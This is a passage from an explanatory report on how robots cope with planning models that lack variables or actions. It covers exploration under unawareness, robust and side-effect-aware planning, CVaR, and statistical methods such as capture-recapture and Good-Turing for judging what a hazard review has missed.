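Researchers have also worked out when a robot that starts without some variables or actions is certain to learn good behavior. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies a decision-maker that doesn't know all of its available actions. The paper adds an "explore" action to an ordinary MDP, and the decision-maker may discover a new action each time it explores.

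Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt finds something, given that one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. If D(t) is always below 1, whether the decision-maker can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on the sum

D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + …

If the sum grows without limit, it can. If the sum is finite, no method can guarantee it. Suppose that D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability of having found nothing after t attempts is then

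(t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The probability of having found nothing is 75% after one attempt and about 55% after ten, and it never falls to 50%. However long the decision-maker explores, it is more likely than not to miss the action, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action is worth. If every attempt instead has a fixed 1% chance of success, the probability of having found nothing after 500 attempts is below 1%.

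A fixed chance is realistic when a robot tries movements at random from a known, finite set. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the idea to robots with continuous movements, such as a humanoid learning to walk, which has far too many possible movements to try.

Halpern and colleagues say that unknown states are less of a problem than unknown actions, because the decision-maker can add a new state when it arrives there. This doesn't help with a missing variable, because the decision-maker doesn't recognize the state as new. To the tray-carrying robot, a wet corridor looks the same as a dry one.

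In Innes and Lascarides's method, an expert helps the robot find missing variables as well as missing actions. The expert stays silent until the robot has performed badly enough for long enough, then tells it that a different action would have been better. Suppose that after one trip the expert says the long corridor would have been better, and after another, the short one. If the two trips looked identical to the robot, the advice seems contradictory. The robot then asks which variable had different values on the two trips, and the expert answers that the floor was wet on one of them.

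They prove that the robot's average loss will eventually fall to or below the level the expert tolerates. The proof assumes that the expert knows the complete true model, always cooperates and never makes a mistake, and that every variable affects which action is best.

One test of the method used the same coffee-fetching problem as Dearden and Boutilier. The robot began with one variable, whether the user had coffee, and one action, moving. It learned the best policy. An agent also learned the best policy in a simulated factory with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action.

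With a more tolerant expert, though, the coffee robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because its policy was already good enough that the expert had no reason to speak. Tolerating an average loss can also hide a rare but serious hazard. In the first building, ignoring wetness adds only about ten seconds to the average trip. An expert who tolerates an average loss of 15 seconds would never mention wetness, even though each fall adds an hour. An expert advising a real robot should therefore also speak up about any single outcome that is bad enough.

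### Testing and adding the variable

The robot's question to the expert is also a good one for a team to ask the people on site: "What was different between the 2:10 trip, when it fell, and the 11:30 trip, when it didn't?" If a cleaner answers that the floor was wet, the team can test this with a few trial runs on a wet floor.

Once the test succeeds, the team has to decide what to do with the robot's earlier experience. The old records don't include wetness, although the team may be able to fill in some of the missing values from saved camera images. Innes and Lascarides' agent discards the old counts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them as a starting point. When it discovers a variable, it shifts a small share of its belief, 10% in their tests, to explanations that include that variable. For example, if it was 80% confident that falls depend only on the route, it becomes 72% confident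 of that and assigns 8% to the explanation that falls depend on both the route and wetness. It then updates these figures with new data. In both test problems, this agent learned faster than one that started again from nothing.

Dietterich warns that every addition to a model may introduce an error, which can spread to other conclusions. For example, a wetness sensor that gives false alarms could make the robot take a longer route with urgent medicine on a dry day. The team should therefore repeat its earlier tests as well as the new one.

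Last, the team checks the new model against the log. If nothing else is missing, the robot should fall on about 30% of trips over wet floors in both corridors, whether or not it fell on the previous trip. If it falls on 40% of wet trips beside the kitchen and 20% elsewhere, another variable is missing, perhaps grease or a slope, and the team has to go back to step 3. The team should do this check in trials with an empty tray before putting the new model into use, because afterward the robot will avoid wet floors and the log will contain few new trips over them.

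## Planning cautiously while variables may be missing

Finding a missing variable and adding it to the model can take months, and the robot usually has to keep working in the meantime. Cautious planning can reduce the harm from an undiscovered variable. But each planning method below needs some hint about the danger, so the robot also needs fallbacks that rely less on its model.

### Marking suspected gaps

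An engineer may suspect that an action has a hidden condition but be unable to confirm it until the robot tries the action. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, lets the engineer record such suspicions as possible preconditions and possible effects. Each is weighted by the engineer's estimate of the probability that it is real, with a default of 1/2.

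A model with K marked gaps has 2ᴷ possible completions, because each gap may or may not be real. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the completions in which the plan reaches its goal.

In an example adapted from Nguyen and colleagues, the tray-carrying robot has to get through a closed door, so it plans to press a wall button and then push the door. The engineer marks three gaps: the button may work only with a staff badge, which the robot doesn't have; pushing may open the door; and pushing may set off an alarm.

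| Badge needed | Push opens door | Push sets off alarm | Door ends up open | Probability with equal weights | Probability if a badge is 90% likely to be needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
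| No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |

The plan succeeds in six of the eight completions, so with equal weights its robustness is 0.75. If the engineer is 90% sure that the button needs a badge, robustness falls to 2 × 0.225 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.55. Pressing the button without pushing the door would score 0.50 with equal weights and 0.10 with the engineer's weights. Pressing the button ten times wouldn't help, because a button that needs a badge fails every time. The alarm doesn't affect the score because it isn't part of the goal.

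More robust plans tend to be longer. In one test, robots had to load heavy containers, and there was a 70% chance that a given manufacturer's robots were too weak. Using robots from k manufacturers therefore gave a success probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3. It took about nine minutes to find a 66-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.4. The longer plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

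Nguyen and colleagues assume that the gaps are independent of each other, which would be false if a power cut disabled both the button and the elevator. They also assume that one of the completions is the true model, which is false whenever nobody suspects the factor that matters. If no engineer marks "floor is dry" as a possible precondition for the short corridor, no completion contains it, and a plan to take that corridor can get a perfect robustness score.

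### Disturbing as little as possible

A robot can also try to leave its surroundings as it found them. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defines a side effect as any change a plan makes to a fact that isn't part of the goal. Their planner can minimize the number of these changes. Alternatively, someone can list goals that other people, animals or robots may have, and the planner adds a penalty for each one that its plan would make impossible to achieve.

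In the main example, a truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. The oil blocks a beaver and a raccoon, which between them have three possible goals. The truck can clean at most three squares. The table shows this problem and two others adapted from standard planning tests.

| Problem | Planning method | Side effects | Others' goals blocked | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
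| Wildlife | Ordinary | 17 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Wildlife | Fewest changes | 13 | 3 | 20.2 |
| Wildlife | Keep goals reachable | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 |
| Floor tiles | Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Floor tiles | Fewest changes | 1 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Floor tiles | Keep goals reachable | Not reported | 0 | 97.2 |
| Storage | Ordinary | 14 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Storage | Fewest changes | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Storage | Keep goals reachable | Not reported | 0 | 16.2 |

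In the wildlife problem, minimizing changes removed four side effects but left all three animal goals blocked. Protecting the goals directly worked better, though it took 76 times as long as ordinary planning. In seven of the twelve problems tested, the ordinary plan blocked nobody's goals, so the extra computation gained nothing by that measure. Klassen and colleagues also warn that protecting the listed goals could lead the robot to disrupt unlisted ones.

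Comparing only the start and end of a plan misses temporary side effects. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, give the example of a robot that leaves the front door open while it goes shopping and locks it when it gets back. They suggest measuring the difference from the starting state after every step and adding up the results.

Another approach is to ask people what the robot may change. In a method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, the robot first looks for a plan that leaves alone every feature it isn't sure it may change. If there is no such plan, it asks a person which of those features it may change, choosing questions that limit how much it could lose by not asking different ones.

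All these methods protect only what the model represents. If the model doesn't include whether a vase is broken, the planner can't count a broken vase as a change, and the robot can't ask whether breaking it is acceptable. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise mention a partial solution, which is to show a person several different plans and let them choose. A porter who knows that the short corridor is wet can pick the plan that uses the long one, even if the model has no variable for wetness. But choosing takes people's time, and it helps here only if the porter knows about the wet floor.

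### Accepting a longer route to avoid harm

Reducing side effects often makes the task slower or more expensive. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, let a person limit this extra cost by setting a slack. Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, gives the example of a task with a minimum cost of 10 and a slack of 5. The robot chooses the least harmful plan that costs at most 15.

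The method has three steps:

1. The robot collects feedback about which actions cause harm.
2. A program learns to predict a harm penalty for each state and action.
3. The planner finds the actions that are good enough for the task, then chooses among them to minimize the penalty.

In step 3, the planner allows an action a in state s only if

Q(s, best action) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) × slack

Here Q is the action value for the task alone. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 5, each action may be at most 0.25 worse than the best one. A loss of 0.25 at every step adds up to at most 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5 after discounting.

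To find how much slack is needed, a program solves the task again with all the harmful actions forbidden. If the minimum cost rises from 10 to 13, a slack of 3 is enough to avoid the known harm completely. If no plan remains, the harm is unavoidable and a person has to choose the slack.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one where a robot pushing a box could dirty a rug and one where a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The slack needed to avoid harm was typically within 15% of the task's cost. When the harm was avoidable, corrections from a simulated supervisor worked better than demonstrations, as in the earlier tests on blind spots.

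People seem willing to accept such a trade-off when the harm is minor. Saisubramanian surveyed people about a robot vacuum and a self-driving car, with 183 valid responses for each, and found that they would generally tolerate less efficient behavior, such as a longer route. They were more positive about the car, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads.

The method can fail when the robot's model lacks the feature that causes the harm. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) explicitly assume that harm correlates with features the robot already represents. In the 2022 tests, they removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's model. The robot then could not distinguish pushing a box on a rug from pushing it on a bare floor, so it received conflicting feedback about the same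 action and learned less well. The car had the same problem when its model lacked puddles and pedestrians.

The slack method also prioritizes the task over avoiding harm. If the cost limit is 15 and the only harmless route costs 16, the robot will take a harmful one. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) therefore considers the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm. An engineer can instead forbid actions that could seriously injure someone, however much this hinders the task.

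### Planning for bad outcomes

Ordinary planning minimizes the average cost, which can hide a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst outcomes. For example, CVaR at the 10% level is the average of the worst 10%. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for a cost Z and a level α as

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of [ w + E[max(Z − w, 0)] / α ]

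The best w is the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins. The second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed w. At α = 1, CVaR is the average cost, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible cost.

In the tray-carrying robot's first building, the model gave the short corridor a fall rate of 0.3% and an average time of 1.18 minutes. The worst 10% of trips consist of the 0.3% with falls, which take 61 minutes, and another 9.7% that take 1 minute:

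(0.003 × 61 + 0.097 × 1) / 0.10 = 2.8 minutes

The long corridor always takes 2 minutes, so a robot that minimizes CVaR at the 10% level would choose it. This choice would add 49 seconds per trip in the first building. In the second building, where the floors are wetter, it would save 2.6 minutes per trip, even though the model has no variable for wetness.

Planning with CVaR protects against this error because it is equivalent to planning against an imaginary adversary who alters the model's probabilities. Suppose the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to η, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by η until they account for all the probability. These are the worst 1/η of the original outcomes, and their average is CVaR at level α = 1/η. In the corridor, η = 10 raises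 the fall rate from 0.3% to 3%, and the expected time becomes 1 + 0.03 × 60 = 2.8 minutes, as before.

Over several steps, the adversary has to share this budget. If δₜ is the factor applied to the transition at step t, then every possible sequence of states must satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

If an adversary with a budget of 10 makes one accident five times as likely, it can therefore at most double the probability of another on the same trip. Dietterich explains that planning against an adversary with no such budget often gives very poor results, because the worst case is so bad.

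But this adversary can't add an outcome the model leaves out. If the engineers have never seen a fall and give falls a probability of zero, multiplying that probability by any factor still gives zero. The short corridor then has a CVaR of 1 minute at every level, and the robot keeps using it. The engineers could add a general "unexpected accident" to the model, but if it is equally likely on every route, it won't help the planner identify the dangerous one.

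The adversary also can't separate wet trips from dry ones if the model doesn't distinguish them. The cautious robot therefore takes the long corridor every day, even when the floor is dry.

Finding the policy with the best CVaR is harder than calculating the CVaR of a given policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that Chow and colleagues' planning algorithm can choose the wrong policy. In one example, the algorithm predicted a CVaR return of 100 for actions whose true value was 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that for some problems, no single policy of the kind this algorithm produces can be best for every starting risk level. An engineer can check a chosen policy by simulating it many times and averaging the worst outcomes.

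### What each method needs

The wet corridor shows how much each method depends on what people already know.

| Method | What it needs | What happens in the wet corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Marked gaps | Someone who suspects the missing factor | The plan for the short corridor scores lower if an engineer marks "floor is dry" as a possible precondition |
| Fewest changes | The affected facts in the model | The robot avoids spills only if the model represents them |
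| Keeping goals reachable | A list of goals and a model of what blocks them | The robot protects a nurse's route only if its model shows that a spill would block it |
| Asking what may change | The affected features in the model | The robot can't ask about spills that it doesn't represent |
| Feedback and slack | Feedback, and harm that correlates with modeled features | The robot may learn to avoid the corridor, but can't tell wet days from dry ones |
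| CVaR | A bad outcome with a probability above zero | The robot takes the long corridor if its model includes even a small chance of falling |

A team can combine these methods, for example by marking suspected gaps and also planning for the worst 10% of outcomes. But if the model has no variable for wetness and gives falls a probability of zero, and nobody suspects or reports a problem, none of the methods will keep the robot out of the short corridor.

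### Fallbacks that need less of the model

People can sometimes remove a danger by changing the robot's surroundings. In a procedure described by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot shows a person examples of its planned routes, and the person chooses the change with the highest value of

harm avoided − cost of the change

The robot then plans again, and the person undoes the change if the robot can no longer do its task or if the harm hasn't decreased. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. In the wet corridor, a non-slip mat could prevent falls without any change to the robot's model, but someone would have to know that the robot was falling.

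Slowing down can help even when nobody knows what the danger is. In the puddle simulation, the car never splashed anyone at low speed, so driving slowly everywhere would have protected pedestrians even if the car's model left out puddles. It would also have doubled the cost of every move. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, whatever the robot hits. But slowing down doesn't prevent every kind of harm, and it makes some worse. If a robot is carrying food that has to stay cold, for example, a slower trip gives the food more time to warm up.

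A second method can take over when the first one fails. Dietterich describes SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic problems. On a set of 1,490 problems, it solved 92% within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single solver. These solvers can tell when they have found a solution, but silent failures show that a robot often can't, so it also needs an independent way to check the result.

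The second method should also use different information. Suppose two safety checks each miss 20% of hazards. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4%, but if both rely on the same incomplete map, they may still miss 20%. In Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking would have been an independent check, but Uber had disabled it.

Asking a person for help works well if the robot recognizes that it needs help and someone can answer in time. The request should describe the situation, not just offer a choice between modeled options. For example, a porter who sees a picture of the corridor may notice water, which the robot's model has no variable for.

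Slowing down is often a better response to a weak warning than stopping, because a robot that stopped for hundreds of false alarms a day would get little done. Stopping makes more sense when the warning is reliable or the possible harm is severe.

Stopping can also cause trouble. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road. The birds didn't move, and the cars couldn't continue until engineers added the knowledge that a car can startle the birds by edging forward. The delay was only an inconvenience, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a robot that stops in front of a fire exit can trap people.

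A team should therefore use the four questions from STPA to review "stop" like any other command. For the tray-carrying robot, stopping may be safe in a wide hallway but dangerous in a doorway during a fire alarm. The team can mark safe stopping places on the map and have the robot go to the nearest one when it is safe to keep moving. If the robot can't move by itself, staff need a way to release its brakes and push it clear.

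## Judging how much a review has missed

Driving slowly limits the harm from variables that a review has missed, but it makes every trip longer. To decide whether to keep reviewing or start relying on the model, a team needs some idea of how much is still missing. It can use the overlap between reviewers' lists to estimate how many variables nobody has thought of, and the robot's own record to estimate how often new surprises will come.

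### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Many teams stop when a round of review produces nothing new. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post about measuring the safety of self-driving cars, describes a similar rule that software companies have used for decades. Engineers test a program every week, fix the bugs they find, and release it once the weekly bug count is low enough. They can also fit a curve to the weekly counts to predict how many bugs further testing would find.

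Whether a review round comes up empty depends on the reviewers as much as on the model. Suppose five variables are still missing. If each has a 50% chance of coming up in a round, the round will miss all five only 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If each has a 10% chance, that rises to 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If the floor is wet only at night and every reviewer works days, ten empty rounds may provide no evidence about wet floors. The post's own rule has the same condition, since it holds only "assuming you're really looking".

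### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population, also works for estimating how many variables a planning model is missing. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. In a review, one reviewer's list of missing variables serves as the marked animals and another's as the second batch.

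Suppose reviewer A finds 12 missing factors, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 factors are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10 factors, which suggests that A finds about 60% of everything there is to find. If A's 12 factors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general,

estimated total = (A's factors × B's factors) ÷ shared factors = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 factors, so they probably missed about 4.

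The estimate changes a lot with the overlap:

| Factors on both lists | Factors found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 1 | 21 | 120 | 99 |

Whoever compares the lists has to decide, for example, whether "slippery floor" and "spilled drink" are the same factor. One such decision can change the estimate from 4 missed factors to 7. If the lists share nothing, the formula divides by zero. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the statistician Chapman's version, which avoids this by adding 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result. For the original lists, it gives 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4.

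Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain that the two-list formula assumes every item is equally easy to find. It also assumes that the reviewers work independently. Reviewers who think alike break these assumptions and make the estimate too low. Suppose 30 factors are missing, and 10 of them matter only at night. A and B both work days and can't think of any of those 10. Of the other 20, A finds 60% and B finds 50%, so they again list 12 and 10 factors and share 6. The formula still gives a total of 20, which implies that the reviewers missed 4 factors, but they missed 14. Talking before writing the lists causes the same error because it increases the overlap.

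Reviewers with different specialties can cause the opposite error. If an engineer lists mostly mechanical factors and a cleaner lists mostly facts about the building, their lists may share only one factor, and the formula will give 120.

### The record in software inspections

Engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a software document. The first users couldn't check their estimates because they didn't know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections of requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected each version. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more from these inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the true number.

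The table shows the median errors of three estimation methods.

| What the method assumes | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All defects are equally easy to find and all inspectors equally good | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty | −52% | −28% |

The two-list formula belongs in the second row. At an error of −45%, a document with 20 defects would get an estimate of 11. Some other methods were closer on average but occasionally failed badly, including one estimate for a team of three that was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors and a method that lets defects differ in difficulty.

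They also tried to correct the error by scaling up each estimate according to the typical error on other documents. For two inspectors and the method in the second row, this tripled the variance of the estimates. The corrected estimates were also too high on documents where the original had been nearly right, and still too low where it had been far too low.

Other studies mostly agree about the direction of the error. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used defects that arose naturally in a student project and found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. The estimates were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again, which requires less accuracy than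 getting the number right.

For the two robot reviewers, an error of −45% would mean that the true total was about 36 and that they had missed 20 factors. The software results may not carry over exactly, but they suggest treating the estimate of 4 as a minimum.

Briand and colleagues mention another study that used a simpler method. Inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of their guesses was zero. This seems to contradict the fault-tree experiment, in which people hardly noticed that whole branches were missing. One possible explanation is that inspectors remember which pages they read carefully and which they skimmed. A person looking for variables missing from a planning model has no such memory to rely on.

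### Hiding known variables from the reviewers

A team can also measure its reviewers directly by removing variables that it knows to be important:

1. Copy the planning model and delete, say, ten variables that affect the robot's results. Delete any preconditions, effects or sensor descriptions that would give them away.
2. Give the copy to the reviewers along with the usual description of the task and site, without telling them about the deletions.
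3. Count how many of the ten they propose.
4. Add any new factors they found to the original model, and discard the copy.

Suppose the reviewers recover 7 of the 10 hidden variables and also propose 14 factors that really were missing from the model. If they also found 70% of all the factors that were really missing, the total is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, and the reviewers have missed 6. This estimate is rough because there are only 10 hidden variables. A score of 7 out of 10 is consistent with a true recovery rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, which would put the total between 15 and 40.

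Briand and colleagues trace this method to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial bugs in software before testing it. They also report that Musa and colleagues objected that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. The same is probably true of hidden variables, since someone has already thought of every one of them. The best variables to hide are those that an earlier review missed and that only an accident or a pattern in the robot's log revealed. When the reviewer is a language model, the team should use unpublished incidents, because its training data may include accounts of famous ones such as the Tempe crash.

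The team should also count each reviewer's useless proposals, because a reviewer who lists almost everything will score well.

Robots can take this kind of test too. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University doctoral thesis, Quartey (2026) calls for tests with deliberately omitted but relevant objects, hidden conditions and changed instructions. In Quartey's example, a robot has to move a book from a table to a sofa. A model with only those three objects is enough to understand the instruction, but the robot may also need to know about an object that blocks its grip. If it repeatedly fails to find a workable grasp, it should inspect what is around the book and expand its model. The test would measure both whether the robot completes the task and whether it recognizes that its model is inadequate.

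This test is a proposal for future work, and the thesis reports no results from it. Two recent benchmarks, *QuestBench* and Xiao and colleagues' tests of HUME, are similar, but in both, the problem or the instruction already refers to what is missing. A test of hazard review would need to omit something that neither the model nor the instruction mentions, such as the wet floor.

Quartey also warns that when several parts of a robot agree, they may all be repeating one mistake. Two language models with similar training could likewise produce overlapping lists because they make the same mistakes. A hidden-variable test is a better check on them than capture-recapture because it compares each list with a known answer.

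### The chance that the next surprise is new

Once the robot is running, its log provides another kind of evidence. *Surprise Metrics* recommends counting surprises, meaning events that reveal a gap in what the designers knew or required. An ordinary software bug doesn't count, so someone has to investigate each incident before classifying it. Near misses and odd but harmless behavior do count if they reveal such a gap.

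Suppose the log contains 400 surprises, sorted into kinds, and 8 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once ÷ all surprises = 8 ÷ 400 = 2%

The method works because the next surprise is in roughly the same position as one taken at random out of the log. For 8 of the 400 surprises, the other 399 include none of the same kind, so the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 8 in 400. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), Good and Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

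To use this figure, the team also needs to know how often surprises happen. If the 400 surprises came from 10,000 trips, a new kind of surprise should appear on about 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.08% of trips, or one in 1,250. A robot that makes 50 trips a day would encounter one about every 25 days.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the least favorable case, the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. With 400 surprises, the typical error in that case is about 4 percentage points, twice the estimate itself.

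The result also depends on how the team sorts its log. If the team treats "wet floor by the kitchen" and "wet floor by the entrance" as separate kinds, more kinds will have only one entry and the estimate will rise. The log also omits spills that nobody noticed. The 2% is the combined chance of every kind not yet seen, and it doesn't measure how serious any of them would be.

A kind of situation that has appeared only once or twice may still be a problem, because a robot can't learn much from two examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to cover such situations. Engineers choose how many examples of each situation a system needs, and the method estimates how often the system will meet situations for which it has fewer.

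### What a run without failures proves

Sometimes there are no failures to count. If a robot failed on 1% of trips, it would complete 300 independent trips without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). After 300 clean trips, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The general form is known as the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

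Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, express the same rule for cars as a driving distance. To show that harmful events happen no more often than an acceptable rate, a car has to drive without a harmful event for −ln(0.05) ≈ 3 times the average distance between events at that rate.

If a failure occurs, the team can't extend the test until the average looks good, because that would give an unsafe robot extra chances to pass. It can allow one failure only if it decides this in advance and runs about 475 trips instead of 300.

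The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. In its first building, the tray-carrying robot falls on 0.3% of trips, so it has a 41% chance of completing 300 trips without falling. If it does, the team would correctly conclude that the rate there is below 1%, but the same robot falls on 6% of trips in the second building. The trips also have to be independent. Trips on one dry afternoon share the same weather, so 300 of them are closer to a single trial of how the robot handles the weather.

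Testers can also fail to vary something because they don't know it matters. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, imagine a self-driving car that has learned, from a coincidence in its training data, to use shirt color to predict whether a person will step into the road. A test plan might cover children, adults, rain and crowded streets without varying shirt color.

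For very rare events, the rule of three requires a lot of testing. In a 2018 presentation, Koopman considered a car with one critical mishap per 100 million miles and put the necessary test distance at 3 to 10 times that interval, or up to a billion miles, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to shorten such tests and found that all had substantial gaps or weaknesses, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. One of the more promising is to split the failure rate into two parts that are easier to measure:

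failure rate = how often the trigger occurs × chance of failure when it does

For the tray-carrying robot, the team could record how often the floor is wet and run separate trials on a wet floor. That would take far fewer trips than measuring the first building's 0.3% fall rate directly. But this works only if the team knows that wet floors are the trigger, so it doesn't help with a variable nobody has thought of.

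### Many rare causes

All these estimates work best when a few common causes account for most failures, and are much less useful when there are many rare causes. The table compares two robots that fail equally often.

| | One common cause | 1,000 rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each cause per trip | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of 300 trips without a failure | 74% | 74% |
| Failures in 10,000 trips | About 10 | About 10 |
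| Different causes seen | 1 | About 10 |
| Good-Turing chance that the next cause is new | 0% | Close to 100% |
| Failure rate after fixing every cause seen | 0 | About 1 in 1,010 |

Unlike the rule of three, Good-Turing can be used to distinguish the two robots, but only after the failures have happened. Fixing those ten causes makes the second robot only 1% safer.

Capture-recapture fails in a different way. If two reviewers each think of 10 of the 1,000 causes at random, there is about a 90% chance that their lists share no causes. The basic formula then divides by zero, and Chapman's version gives 11 × 11 ÷ 1 − 1 = 120, far below the true 1,000. In this situation, general protections such as a lower speed will probably help more than another search for individual causes.

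### What vehicle standards require

Two safety standards for automated vehicles deal with hazards their designers haven't identified. ISO 21448 concerns harm from vehicles in which nothing has broken, including harm from missing variables. As Betschinske and colleagues summarize it, a manufacturer first searches for hazards and the conditions that trigger them, and sets limits on acceptable risk. It then has to show that the remaining risk is within those limits for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. The recommended methods include exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. After release, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring the vehicles, partly to check whether its risk estimate was right.

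The requirement concerns the risk from unknown scenarios, not their number, so a method like the rule of three fits it better than capture-recapture. In one of the standard's examples, a car's automatic brakes must not engage falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If human drivers caused one such collision every 2 million kilometers, the car would have to cover about 6 million kilometers without braking falsely.

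The other standard is UL 4600, whose current edition is *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023). It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also requires a hazard log and emphasizes checking that the safety case is reasonably complete. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a main contributor to the standard, an independent assessor must audit the safety case for completeness. The assessor may work for the company being audited.

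UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators to find errors in the safety case itself. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines these as measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the argument has a gap.

The team with the tray-carrying robot could apply this idea by tracking how often the robot falls. Its model selects the short corridor, which is faster on average only if the robot falls on fewer than 1 trip in 60. In the second building, the robot falls on about 1 trip in 17, so the team would learn within a few weeks that the model doesn't suit that building. Tracking falls requires no wetness sensor and would work equally well if the cause were grease.

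Even mandatory hazard analysis misses some accidents. *Reducing unknown risk*, a review of research on industrial accidents, finds a significant gap between the accidents that companies foresaw and the major accidents that happened.

### Deciding on another round

Another round of review is worthwhile if its likely findings matter more than the time it takes. In the second building, leaving out wetness adds 4.6 − 1.2 = 3.4 minutes to each trip, or about 57 hours over 1,000 trips. A one-in-ten chance of finding such a factor would save nearly 6 hours of robot time on average, which would justify a two-hour interview with a night cleaner. When a missing variable could lead to an injury, delay is the wrong measure, and the team should keep reviewing well past the point where the time saved would justify it.

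The team should decide when to stop the review before it begins. Otherwise, the review will probably end only because the launch date has arrived. The team might require at least four separate lists, including one from someone who works nights, and require the reviewers to find at least eight of ten hidden variables. If they find fewer, the variables they missed can help the team choose whom to ask next. If all of those variables concern cleaning, for example, the next reviewer should be a cleaner.
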